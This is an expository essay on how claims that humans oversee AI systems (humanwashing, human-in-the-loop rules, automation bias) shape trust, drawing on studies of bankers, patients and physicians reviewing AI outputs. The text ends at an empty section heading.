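# How claims of human control shape public and regulatory trust in AI

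## What it means to claim that humans control an AI system

A claim of human control is a statement to users, the public or a regulator that people review or supervise an AI system, or can override it or shut it down. Companies and public agencies make such claims about software that recommends medical treatment, scores criminal defendants, drives cars or picks out military targets. They do so to address the common fear that a machine will make a serious mistake and nobody will stop it. Legislators and courts have often accepted this reassurance. Some laws now allow an AI system only if a person takes part in its decisions, but whether that requirement makes sense depends on what the person can do.

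*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, describes two hospitals that use the same AI program, DocBot, to write treatment plans. AutoMedica automates the plans completely, while BetterTogether has doctors review them and make changes where they see fit. A growing number of studies find that people feel more comfortable with an AI system when a human takes part, so BetterTogether can expect a warmer reception. But if it tells patients only that a doctor reviews every plan, they may assume that the doctor will also catch errors, consider their particular circumstances, explain the diagnosis, listen to objections and answer for mistakes, none of which the hospital has promised.

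### Four kinds of claim

In the most demanding arrangement, a person makes the final decision in every case, and nothing takes effect until they do. This is usually called having a human in the loop. Canada's federal government requires it for decisions with a high social impact.

A weaker claim is that a person monitors the system while it acts by itself. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humanwashing* that this person is "on the loop", meaning able to intervene but not required to. This claim implies that somebody will notice trouble in time, although most individual decisions will go through without anyone looking at them.

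Other claims concern the power to override an AI system. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to predict which children are likely to be removed from their homes because of neglect or abuse, and child welfare staff see the prediction when they choose which families to investigate. When people feared that the algorithm would dictate decisions, the county replied that "supervisors have full discretion over call screening decisions". *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes this reply and several like it. Northpointe, the company behind the criminal risk score COMPAS, acknowledges that the tool makes mistakes and advises agencies to encourage staff to override it. The county's and the company's statements establish that staff can override the algorithms, but not how often they do so or whether it improves the results.

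Finally, a claim of human control can mean that someone can switch the system off. A factory robot has a stop button, but shutting down a large AI service may mean halting one task, closing the service or ending every use of a model, and these differ greatly in difficulty. The claim implies a limit on how long harm can continue, but not that anyone has examined the system's outputs.

Speakers often move from one of these claims to another, partly because the word "loop" has more than one sense. Wilson and colleagues trace it to early diagrams of remotely supervised machines, in which information flowed from sensors to a person and instructions flowed back to the motors. In everyday speech, though, keeping someone in the loop means only passing on news, with no expectation that they will act on it. Wilson and colleagues call exploiting this confusion "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.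 It means mentioning a human to put a system in the best light, with no evidence that the human has any effect. Scholars also use "in the loop" loosely, sometimes on purpose. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as in the loop, including people who merely watch and people who can do no good, because lawmakers tend to think that way.

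### When oversight works

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin with the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what must be true of a person who can reliably do that. They arrive at four conditions, each necessary and jointly sufficient:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is a reviewer's objection in a workplace where nobody acts on objections.
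- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion and drink can defeat this, but so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. Prejudice or indifference can get in the way, and so can a second role, as when a manager must both pick the best job candidates and guard against unfair selection.

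Effectiveness in this sense comes in degrees, and a person counts as effective when they are effective enough for the setting. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much is enough, which is what a regulator would most like to know.

Suppose a doctor at BetterTogether actually opens and signs every plan. The hospital's claim is then literally true, even if she has no authority to change a plan and so lacks causal power. It is also true if she cannot tell how DocBot reached its diagnosis and has a few seconds to think about it, if she is at the end of a double shift, or if the hospital demands a written report for each override but none for an approval. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who doubt they could justify an override in such a report may decide not to make one. In all these cases, the hospital's records would show a review for every plan.

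A small study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, shows how limited time can affect oversight. Four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or roughly 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. These are the impressions of a dozen people, and they don't show that selective checking catches more errors. Still, they give some reason to doubt that "we review every one" describes the best arrangement.

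Even a rested, willing and well-informed doctor is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what the machine missed, without enough checking. Experimenters have measured this effect in physicians. Psychologists distinguish commission errors, where someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from omission errors, where someone fails to act because no alert came. The bias is less foolish than its name suggests, because it is rational to focus on other things when a system is nearly always right. After a long stretch without bad consequences, people also slip into what researchers call "learned carelessness", so they tend to monitor more reliable systems less closely.

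### Trust and what would justify it

Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable a system and its safeguards are. In-Mind supposes that DocBot gets 90% of diagnoses right and doctors get 80%. If the doctor at BetterTogether substitutes her own diagnosis whenever she disagrees, the final answer is always hers and accuracy falls to 80%. If she approves everything instead, accuracy stays at 90%, which is what AutoMedica achieves without her. She improves on 90% only if, among the cases she changes, she is right more often than DocBot was. To do that, she has to recognise when DocBot is wrong, even though it is generally the better diagnostician.

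Wilson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations did worse on decision tasks but better on creative ones. They also did worse where the AI outperformed the humans and better where it did not. A patient who chooses BetterTogether for its accuracy may therefore trust the doctor's presence more than she should.

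Her choice is an example of public reliance. Regulatory reliance occurs when an official gives something in return for the claim, and Green documents several versions. Washington State permits public agencies to use facial recognition in certain instances, provided that high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an organisation can try to gain an exemption by adding a person. Laws and bills in Brazil and Québec permitted solely automated decisions but attached protections for the people affected. Decisions that involved a human fell outside those provisions and so carried a lighter duty.

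Such terms give companies a reason to mention a human and say no more. Wilson and colleagues cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. Mistakes also affect more people when regulators rely on a claim of human control. A patient who trusts the claim too much bears the consequences herself and may be able to go elsewhere, but an official's misplaced trust affects people who may never have heard the claim.

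### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green makes the most developed criticism of these policies. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about criminal risk assessments and the Allegheny tool. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen require human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He then asked whether people can do what each approach requires of them.

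Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to evade. Read literally, they stop applying once an organisation hires someone to approve outputs without examining them. Requiring human discretion works little better, because people judge poorly when to override a system. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants whom the tool would release, and they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. None of the policies precisely defines "meaningful" involvement, but Green finds that they require the reviewer to be able to disagree with the algorithm, to understand it and to weigh all the relevant information independently. Judges can already disagree, with the results described above.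 In several experiments, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated outputs, persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify them.

Green also concludes from this that requiring oversight is itself harmful. It reassures legislators and the public about systems they might otherwise reject, and it moves blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it. His main example is Detroit, where police arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match. The three companies that produced the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief told a television interviewer that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the department's system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline, but Green thinks the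 chief and the vendors, who put the system into use, bore more of the responsibility.

The evidence for the first conclusion is broad but has exceptions. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. In Michigan, a state system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment benefit fraud with no human involved, and a later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44% when a human reviewer took part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but human review appears to have prevented many false accusations while still letting far too many through. Green's second conclusion rests more on argument and example than on measurement. He does not show how many agencies would have decided against using a flawed system if they could not point to a human overseeing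 it. Part of his position does not need that evidence, though. If police facial recognition is unjust even when accurate, as he believes, a flawless reviewer would only make it harder to oppose.

He proposes institutional oversight in two stages, rather than removing the humans and letting the algorithms run. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision. Some uses are ruled out however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency weighs how much discretion the decision needs against how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthy here means that the algorithm gives validated and reliable advice, not that people trust it. Humans should make the decision alone if it needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, while a trustworthy algorithm can mostly handle a routine decision. In between, humans decide by default unless research shows that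 the algorithm helps. If the plan includes human oversight, the agency must show that the oversight works, through experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners before adoption, and through monitoring afterwards.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve it before anyone uses the system. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's approval for surveillance technology, after public reports and an open meeting. This process would be slow, and Green concedes that the problem of robust public participation is still unsolved. But it would sensibly require an agency to show that a reviewer helps, instead of letting it simply name one.

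### Other reasons to have a human there

Much of Green's evidence concerns the quality of decisions. Crootof and colleagues point out that lawmakers may want a human for other reasons, and identify nine roles. The obvious one is correction, which includes fitting a general recommendation to a particular person, as when a doctor knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses the blood transfusions the software assumes. A human can also provide resilience by taking over when the system breaks down, or give reasons for a decision so that the person affected can accept or contest it. Some people think that human attention to a weighty decision is a matter of dignity. Others want somebody to bear responsibility, or want friction, since a person slows a process that could do damage at machine speed. A human can be the interface between the system and its users, or can be there to protect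 a job. Finally, a human can be a mere stand-in, a sign that somebody has done something about the risk, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop today are stand-ins.

Some of these purposes are worth pursuing even if they reduce accuracy. A patient might reasonably prefer a hospital where she can argue with someone, even if doctors were shown to rarely improve on DocBot's diagnoses. This is a good reply to anyone who treats oversight purely as error correction, but it is a weaker defence of the policies Green surveyed, because the other purposes have preconditions too. A doctor who cannot follow DocBot's reasoning can offer only a rationalisation after the fact, and a doctor who cannot change the plan cannot hear an appeal.

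The gap between claimed and actual control does the most damage when responsibility is assigned. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Organisations can still blame someone who has none of these. Crootof and colleagues call such a person a "liability sponge", a term M. C. Elish coined with Tim Hwang, or a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for someone who absorbs the impact of an accident to protect the technology and the people who built it. Being called an overseer also doesn't reliably make people feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one.

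One solution is to rely less on a single reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of oversight, using the example of AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects individual reports, developers watch for declining performance over many scans and retrain the model, and a compliance officer can order retraining after patient reports. A hospital organised like this might truthfully claim human control even though its radiologists miss errors, but it would have to describe the whole arrangement rather than just say that "a doctor reviews every scan".

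### Appearing to be in charge

What patients see may have little to do with how much control humans actually have. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human is in the loop, meaning that they have real influence over particular cases, from whether a human appears to be. The two can match, as in a traditional court that visibly runs on human judgment or a routine process that is openly automatic. They can also differ in either direction. Faux automation, for example, hides human work behind a machine. Google's telephone booking assistant, Duplex, seemed fully automatic, but in 2019 the company acknowledged that a human started about a quarter of its calls.

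The opposite mismatch is "skeuomorphic humanity", after the design term for an ornament left over from an older technology, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. One example is a chatbot that passes for a person. Another is a human clerk at a motor vehicle office who listens to a plea but has no authority to grant it. BetterTogether's doctor is like the clerk if she cannot change the plan. Patients who appeal to her waste their effort, and citizens cannot properly debate whether to automate medical decisions if they do not know that the hospital already has. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues allow that a human appearance is sometimes worth keeping for its own sake, as when a patient receives terrible news. They also admit that their scheme is simplified, because people may correctly see that a human is present but misjudge what that human does. That mistake is probably the more common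 one with claims of human control.

A claim that humans control an AI system can be examined by asking what the developer or official claimed, who relied on the claim, what the human could do, and what followed. *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about the use of COMPAS in criminal sentencing, shows how the answers can diverge. The claim was that judges would keep their discretion because the score would inform their sentences but not determine them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on this claim and allowed sentencing judges to use COMPAS on that condition. Judges could disregard a score, and the court required a list of known concerns to accompany it. But the court also praised risk assessments as reliable, so judges received, as Green puts it, conflicting guidance. Loomis's sentence stood because the trial court would supposedly have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green observes that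 if scores may inform only the sentences that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use them.

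## What people do when told that a human checked the AI: a bank experiment and its counterparts

People risk nothing by saying that a human's involvement makes them more comfortable with an AI system. A large German savings bank provided a better test in 2021, when it was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) describe producing loan advice with and without a human banker and giving it to customers who could gain or lose money by following it.

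### What the bankers changed

The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from a lending platform. The network estimated a loan's chance of default from seven facts, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. It predicted the outcome correctly for 73% of the loans in a separate test set. It recommended investing whenever that had a higher expected payoff than keeping the money, and it placed each loan in one of the bank's seven risk classes.

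Twenty-seven experienced bankers then assessed ten loans each. For each loan, they first recommended for or against investing and chose a risk class. After seeing the AI's risk class, they answered again, and this second answer was final. They had some reason to take care, because the researchers picked two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid ten euros for each correct one.

Seeing the AI's rating moved the bankers closer to it, but they were not rubber-stamping, since their final recommendation still differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Their advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the advice. That is a fair reading, although a sample of 27 bankers with ten loans each was too small to detect a small change in either direction.

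### What the customers did

For the second stage, the researchers chose ten of the loans and took the bankers' most common advice on each. The AI and the bankers both gave the right recommendation seven times. They disagreed about two loans. The bankers corrected the AI's mistake on one and replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one on the other. So customers had no good reason to prefer the bankers' advice for its accuracy.

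Research assistants recruited 137 visitors at two branches, and the researchers excluded seven who had given the same answer to everything. Each customer had 100 euros to invest or keep for each of ten loans. Customers decided on all ten, received advice and decided again. A lottery later paid some of them the actual result of one decision. The researchers randomly assigned each customer one of three labels for the advice. Forty-five customers read that it came from an AI, 42 that it came from a bank manager who had worked with an AI, and 43 that it came from a bank manager. The last two groups received the same advice, but the researchers left the AI out of the third label.

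On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time if they thought a banker had worked with the AI, and 68% if they thought it came from the AI alone. Yang and colleagues estimated that, across all ten loans, the banker's involvement made customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to end up agreeing with the advice, after adjusting for differences in the advice and in customers' ages and first choices.

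The effect was 21 points for loans that the adviser rated as riskier than moderate. For the safer loans it was 9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that a human matters more when people are unsure what to do, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the effects may not differ. Yang and colleagues call this part of the evidence "not conclusive by any means".

Customers benefited from following the advice because most of it was right. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were about 45% higher with the banker's involvement than with the AI alone. The estimate uses the logarithm of payoffs, which gives total losses very heavy weight, so it doesn't mean customers earned 45% more euros.

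### Better advice, or just more comfortable advice?

Customers who read that the advice came from a banker followed it about as often as those who read that it came from a banker with an AI, and if anything slightly more often. This is good evidence against the idea that customers were persuaded because they thought a banker and an AI would know more together than the AI did alone. If that were the reason, hiding the AI should have made the advice less persuasive, because customers would have thought they were hearing from only one adviser. The result doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that they thought bankers were better than AI at judging loans.

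The labels also complicate the comparison. Customers who read about a banker, with or without the AI, also read that the banker's commission was designed to serve their interests and that the banker had no incentive to mislead them. The description of the AI had no such assurance, but included an explanation of deep neural networks and a figure for how many defaults the AI had caught. Customers might have followed the banker because of the promise about commission, which would equally explain why mentioning the AI made no difference.

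Yang and colleagues addressed both problems with an online experiment in 2024. They recruited 100 German speakers and kept 87 for the analysis. Everyone saw the same ten loans and the same advice, under descriptions of nearly equal length that didn't mention commission. Half read that the advice came from an AI, and half that it came from a bank adviser with access to one. Both groups read that the advice was right about 70% of the time. Mentioning the adviser again made people more likely to follow the advice, by 7 percentage points. That is less than half the bank experiment's estimate, although with samples this small the true effects could be the same.

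Before learning who their adviser was, participants guessed how accurate each kind would be. On average they expected an AI to be right 69% of the time, a banker 65%, and a banker using an AI 76%. Accounting for these expectations barely changed the estimated effect. Participants expected bankers working alone to be the least accurate, which makes it less likely that the bank's customers had followed the banker out of special faith in bankers.

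Yang and colleagues explain the results with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s. It holds that a message can persuade people by a central route, through its content and quality, or by a peripheral route, through some other cue, such as an appealing source. On this reading, a banker's involvement is a peripheral cue, and people follow the advice because they feel better about relying on it, particularly when they are uncertain.

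The online experiment gives this explanation some support. Participants who had been less sure of their first choices reported feeling more comfortable and content with the advice when a banker was involved, and people who felt that way were more likely to follow it. Beliefs about the adviser's expertise showed no similar pattern. Few people seemed to want someone to share the blame, since only 17% gave the adviser any responsibility for their decision.

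But accounting for comfort reduced the effect only from 7 points to 6, so most of it remains unexplained. The researchers also asked about comfort after people had made their final choices, and someone who has just followed advice has a reason to say they are comfortable with it. The three questions about expertise worked so poorly as a scale that the researchers dropped one. The experiments provide fairly good evidence that expected accuracy was not the main reason people followed the banker, but weaker evidence that the reason was emotional.

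Both experiments were small. The one at the bank involved 130 customers at two branches, and in 2021 most of them had probably never received financial advice from an AI. Most importantly, these customers benefited from following the advice. Yang and colleagues warn that the same label could hurt people when the advice is poor, by leading them to follow recommendations they might otherwise have ignored.

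The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) describes a Canadian experiment in which participants received either a sound or an unsound investment suggestion from a human, an AI, or a human using an AI tool. Those advised by a human using an AI tool followed the suggestion most closely. Their investments deviated from it 9% less than those of people advised by a human alone, and 6% less than those of people advised by an AI alone. We can't tell from these overall results whether the human's involvement also made people more likely to follow the unsound suggestions, which is what a regulator would most need to know. Canada does not allow firms to give investors recommendations without human oversight, so its rules favour the kind of advice that participants followed most closely.

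### When mentioning a human doesn't help

*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), a more recent paper in *Psychology and Marketing*, found nearly the opposite. In its first experiment, participants read identical investment reports labelled as coming from a human, a "black-box" AI, a "glass-box" AI or an AI under human supervision. The labels had only small effects on how credible participants found the report, with human-supervised AI rated lowest, and no effect on what they invested.

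The second experiment compared five things that people might infer from a label. One of them, which the paper calls perceived oversight adequacy, is the belief that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it". It accounted for more of the link between the supposed source and its credibility than any of the other four.

This may help explain why the bank's label worked and the label "human-supervised AI" did not. The bank told customers that a manager with relevant expertise always made the final recommendation. "Supervised" could mean that someone only glanced at the report, or oversaw the AI without reading its reports. But the two studies also differed in country, year and task, and the small differences between labels in the later study give little reason to think that people generally dislike supervised AI.

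The studies also give competing explanations of why a human matters. If a human's presence simply comforts people, a brief mention should be enough. If people want to know whether someone competent has checked the work, the mention must give them some reason to believe it. In that case, a company that wants to be trusted would have to explain more, but not necessarily do more. The report in the first experiment was identical under every label, so differences in people's opinions of it could come only from what they were told about its origin.

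Some results also conflict because studies compare human-checked AI with different things. The bank compared it with AI alone, whereas *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024) compared it with a human analyst working without AI. In experiments with 3,600 Americans, people adjusted their expectations of investment returns less in response to a forecast if the analyst had used AI, because they found the forecast less credible. Doctors who use AI may also be trusted less. In a 2025 survey summarised in OPEN MINDS's *Public Has Negative Perceptions Of AI Use In Health Care Settings*, 1,276 American adults saw fictitious advertisements for physicians and rated those who advertised their use of AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic than those who didn't mention it.

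So a hospital that replaces an automatic system with one that doctors review can expect the announcement to reassure people. But a hospital whose doctors used to work alone may lose trust by making the same announcement, because patients learn from it that the doctors now use AI.

### What people will trade for a human

People choosing between real services care about more than whether a human is involved. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) tested how much human involvement matters with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options whose features vary at random. In December 2019, about 2,000 people in the UK compared pairs of AI-assisted systems for processing permit applications. Everyone considered work visas. Half then considered parking permits based on location, where officials had little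 discretion, and the other half considered permits based on need and caring responsibilities, where officials had a lot.

The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the chance that people would choose a system, in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
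| Cost rises from £10 to the highest price offered (£1,000 for visas, £100 for parking) | −20 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Official makes 25% of the decision instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Human involvement mattered much less than accuracy or cost. For visas, raising the human share of the decision from zero to 75% had less than a quarter of the effect of raising accuracy from 80% to 99%. The effects for parking permits were weaker still, and none was statistically significant. Human involvement made little or no difference to how fair people thought the systems were.

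Horvath and colleagues found little sign that people forgave a system's other faults when humans were more involved, although they had also expected this. People who saw that an algorithm was often wrong objected about as much even when an official made most of the decision. The main exception was that people minded paying £100 for a parking permit somewhat less when officials with little discretion did more of the work, perhaps because people could see what they were paying for.

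For permits based on need, people seemed to prefer giving officials only a small share of the decision, though the preference was slight enough that it could be due to chance. The preference is surprising because a person's judgement should be most valuable when applicants' circumstances differ. Participants may have worried about favouritism, or about officials judging their family lives, but they weren't asked why.

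These results have two important limits. Participants saw each system's accuracy and cost in a table, which a real applicant almost never gets. Without those figures, people may take a human's involvement as a sign of accuracy and so give it more weight. The human shares are also hard to picture, since few people know what it would mean for an official to make 75% of a decision. Even in the version with no human share, an administrator "processes the application" while the algorithm makes the whole decision, so the experiment had no condition without a human. It compared officials who only handled the paperwork with officials who had a real say, and people cared surprisingly little about the difference.

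### How much involvement is enough

*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) described the human's role in words instead of percentages. Participants read about decisions on where to send police, which students a school should admit and where to settle refugees. In different versions, a human decided alone, a human used an algorithm's prediction as additional information, a human usually followed the algorithm, or the algorithm decided alone. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure without learning the outcome.

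Participants thought it fairest for a human to decide with the algorithm's prediction as additional information, and least fair for the algorithm to decide alone, partly because they expected some procedures to be more accurate than others. This broadly agrees with the bank experiment. The ratings in between are more worrying. Participants rated decisions by an official who usually deferred to the algorithm about as fair as decisions made entirely by a human, even though they knew the official approved most of the algorithm's outputs, which is close to rubber-stamping.

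People's opinion of the human matters too. Participants rated decisions in the policing examples as less fair than in the others, especially decisions made by humans alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force employed few Black officers. Telling people that an officer makes the final decision will not reassure those who trust officers less than cameras.

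All these participants judged a procedure before anything had gone wrong. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked how people react after a patient has been harmed. According to a summary by Cambridge Judge Business School, where Kim works, people in the first of their two studies held a hospital more responsible and were more likely to consider legal action if AI had been involved in the harm than if only a doctor had.

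The second study varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. In one version, the AI did the main work with limited oversight from the doctor. In another, the doctor reviewed the AI's output or built on it. In the third, the doctor assessed the case independently and incorporated the AI's input. Only this third version, in which the doctor was most involved, made people blame the hospital less and feel less inclined to complain. Having the doctor review the AI's output, which is what hospitals usually mean when they say a doctor checks it, had neither effect.

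It makes sense that people would be harder to satisfy after an injury. Patients can expect a reviewing doctor to catch mistakes, but an injured patient knows that the doctor missed one and might reasonably think that the hospital promised a safeguard that failed. A claim of human control can therefore help a hospital introduce an AI system but be of little use to it in a dispute.

Believing that a human is present can also change the quality of the service. Cambridge Judge Business School describes another study that Kim co-authored, in which people reported symptoms for a fictional medical case. Those who thought they were writing to an AI gave poorer descriptions than those who thought they were writing to a doctor. A patient who expects a doctor to read her answers may therefore get better advice because she has described her symptoms better, even if the doctor contributes nothing.

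### Whether people can tell real review from nominal review

A claim of human control is most likely to raise trust when the alternative is full automation and the description suggests that a competent person makes the decision. It is least likely to help when people expected a human working alone, when they distrust the human, or when they can see that the system is expensive or often wrong. None of these conditions depends on whether the human review improves anything.

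People do notice some differences in a human's role when researchers describe it clearly. They thought it fairer for an official to weigh an algorithm's prediction than to go along with it most of the time, and they blamed a hospital less if its doctor had made an independent assessment. But when the researchers in the bank experiment left the AI out of the label, customers had no way of knowing that a neural network had influenced the advice. They followed it about as often as the customers who did know.

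Patients face the same difficulty, and some assume that doctors do what they think doctors ought to do. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of earlier studies, quotes one patient who believed that "the doctor always has the responsibility to be checking for you". In focus groups for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients likewise wanted a physician to be responsible for every decision. The physicians accepted this responsibility but pointed out that they had no control over how the AI systems were designed or worked. A patient who hears only that her doctor remains responsible could easily miss this lack of control.

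This gives organisations an opportunity to mislead people. Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaboration between doctors and machines. That is good advice if the doctors make their own assessments. But the participants in Choi and colleagues' research responded to a description. A hospital could use the same description while giving its doctors a few seconds to approve each output, and patients would have no obvious way to find out.

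An appeal is easier to test, because the person affected can file one and see whether anybody answers her objections or changes the decision. Participants in Horvath and colleagues' experiment seem to have valued this. Losing the right to appeal lowered their preference for a visa system about twice as much as a 75% human share in the decision raised it.

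## How well physicians catch a wrong AI: experiments on automation bias

A patient who hears that a doctor reviews an AI's output will probably assume the doctor would notice if the AI stopped working properly. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* by giving 48 physicians an AI that got steadily worse.

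### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further hint that something was wrong.

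Half the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. Answering first is a cognitive forcing technique, meant to make people think before they accept a machine's answer.

With the AI's help, participants got 81% right in the first block and 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have done better to accept every recommendation. In the second and third, they were more accurate than the AI, which got 60% and 50% right, but less accurate than participants working unaided. Unaided accuracy, which the researchers could measure only in the group that judged first, did not decline significantly, even in the last block with its mismatched pictures. Harder recordings are therefore unlikely to explain the fall. The physicians could still classify the sounds about as well as before,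 but the AI's errors led them to wrong answers.

In the last block, the group that judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. With 24 people in each group, the difference may not hold up in a larger study, but the experiment gave no sign that judging first helped.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Despite ten wrong answers in a row, average trust in the system fell only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much. In the group that judged first, even confidence in the unaided answers fell, although those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians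 who had read about the 96% doubted themselves instead of the machine.

Eighteen of the participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other test results, either of which might have revealed that the AI was wrong. But they also had no queue of patients, and a real system would probably fail less abruptly, which would make its errors harder to notice.

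### Wrong advice from a language model

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

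Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups, so the loss on the flawed cases was presumably closer to 28 points.

The trial may show only that bad information misleads physicians, not that they have automation bias. A textbook with the same errors might have misled them as much, and the trial had no group that received the errors from a human. An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say*, supports this interpretation. It gave physicians advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice made the physicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried.

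Doctors may therefore be no more likely to accept bad advice from a machine than from a colleague. If so, teaching them to be suspicious of AI in particular might not address the cause. But this does little to support the claim that a doctor's review makes an AI safe. A hospital that makes this claim needs its doctors to catch the AI's errors, even if they would miss the same errors from a colleague.

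### Evidence that contradicts the AI

In practice, doctors can also learn that an AI is wrong by watching what happens to their patients. In the first of two online experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

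The classification did not predict how much patients would benefit from the drug. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. Yet physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

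The physicians' trust in the label limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three untreated, too few for a useful comparison. Patients kept recovering, so the drug seemed effective and the AI seemed correct.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The label was the only thing participants knew about a patient, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so going along with the AI was reasonable at the start. Their failure to change course over 60 patients is harder to excuse. Participants' general attitudes towards AI made no measurable difference, so a hospital could not have solved the problem by picking sceptics as reviewers.

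### Why reviewers miss errors

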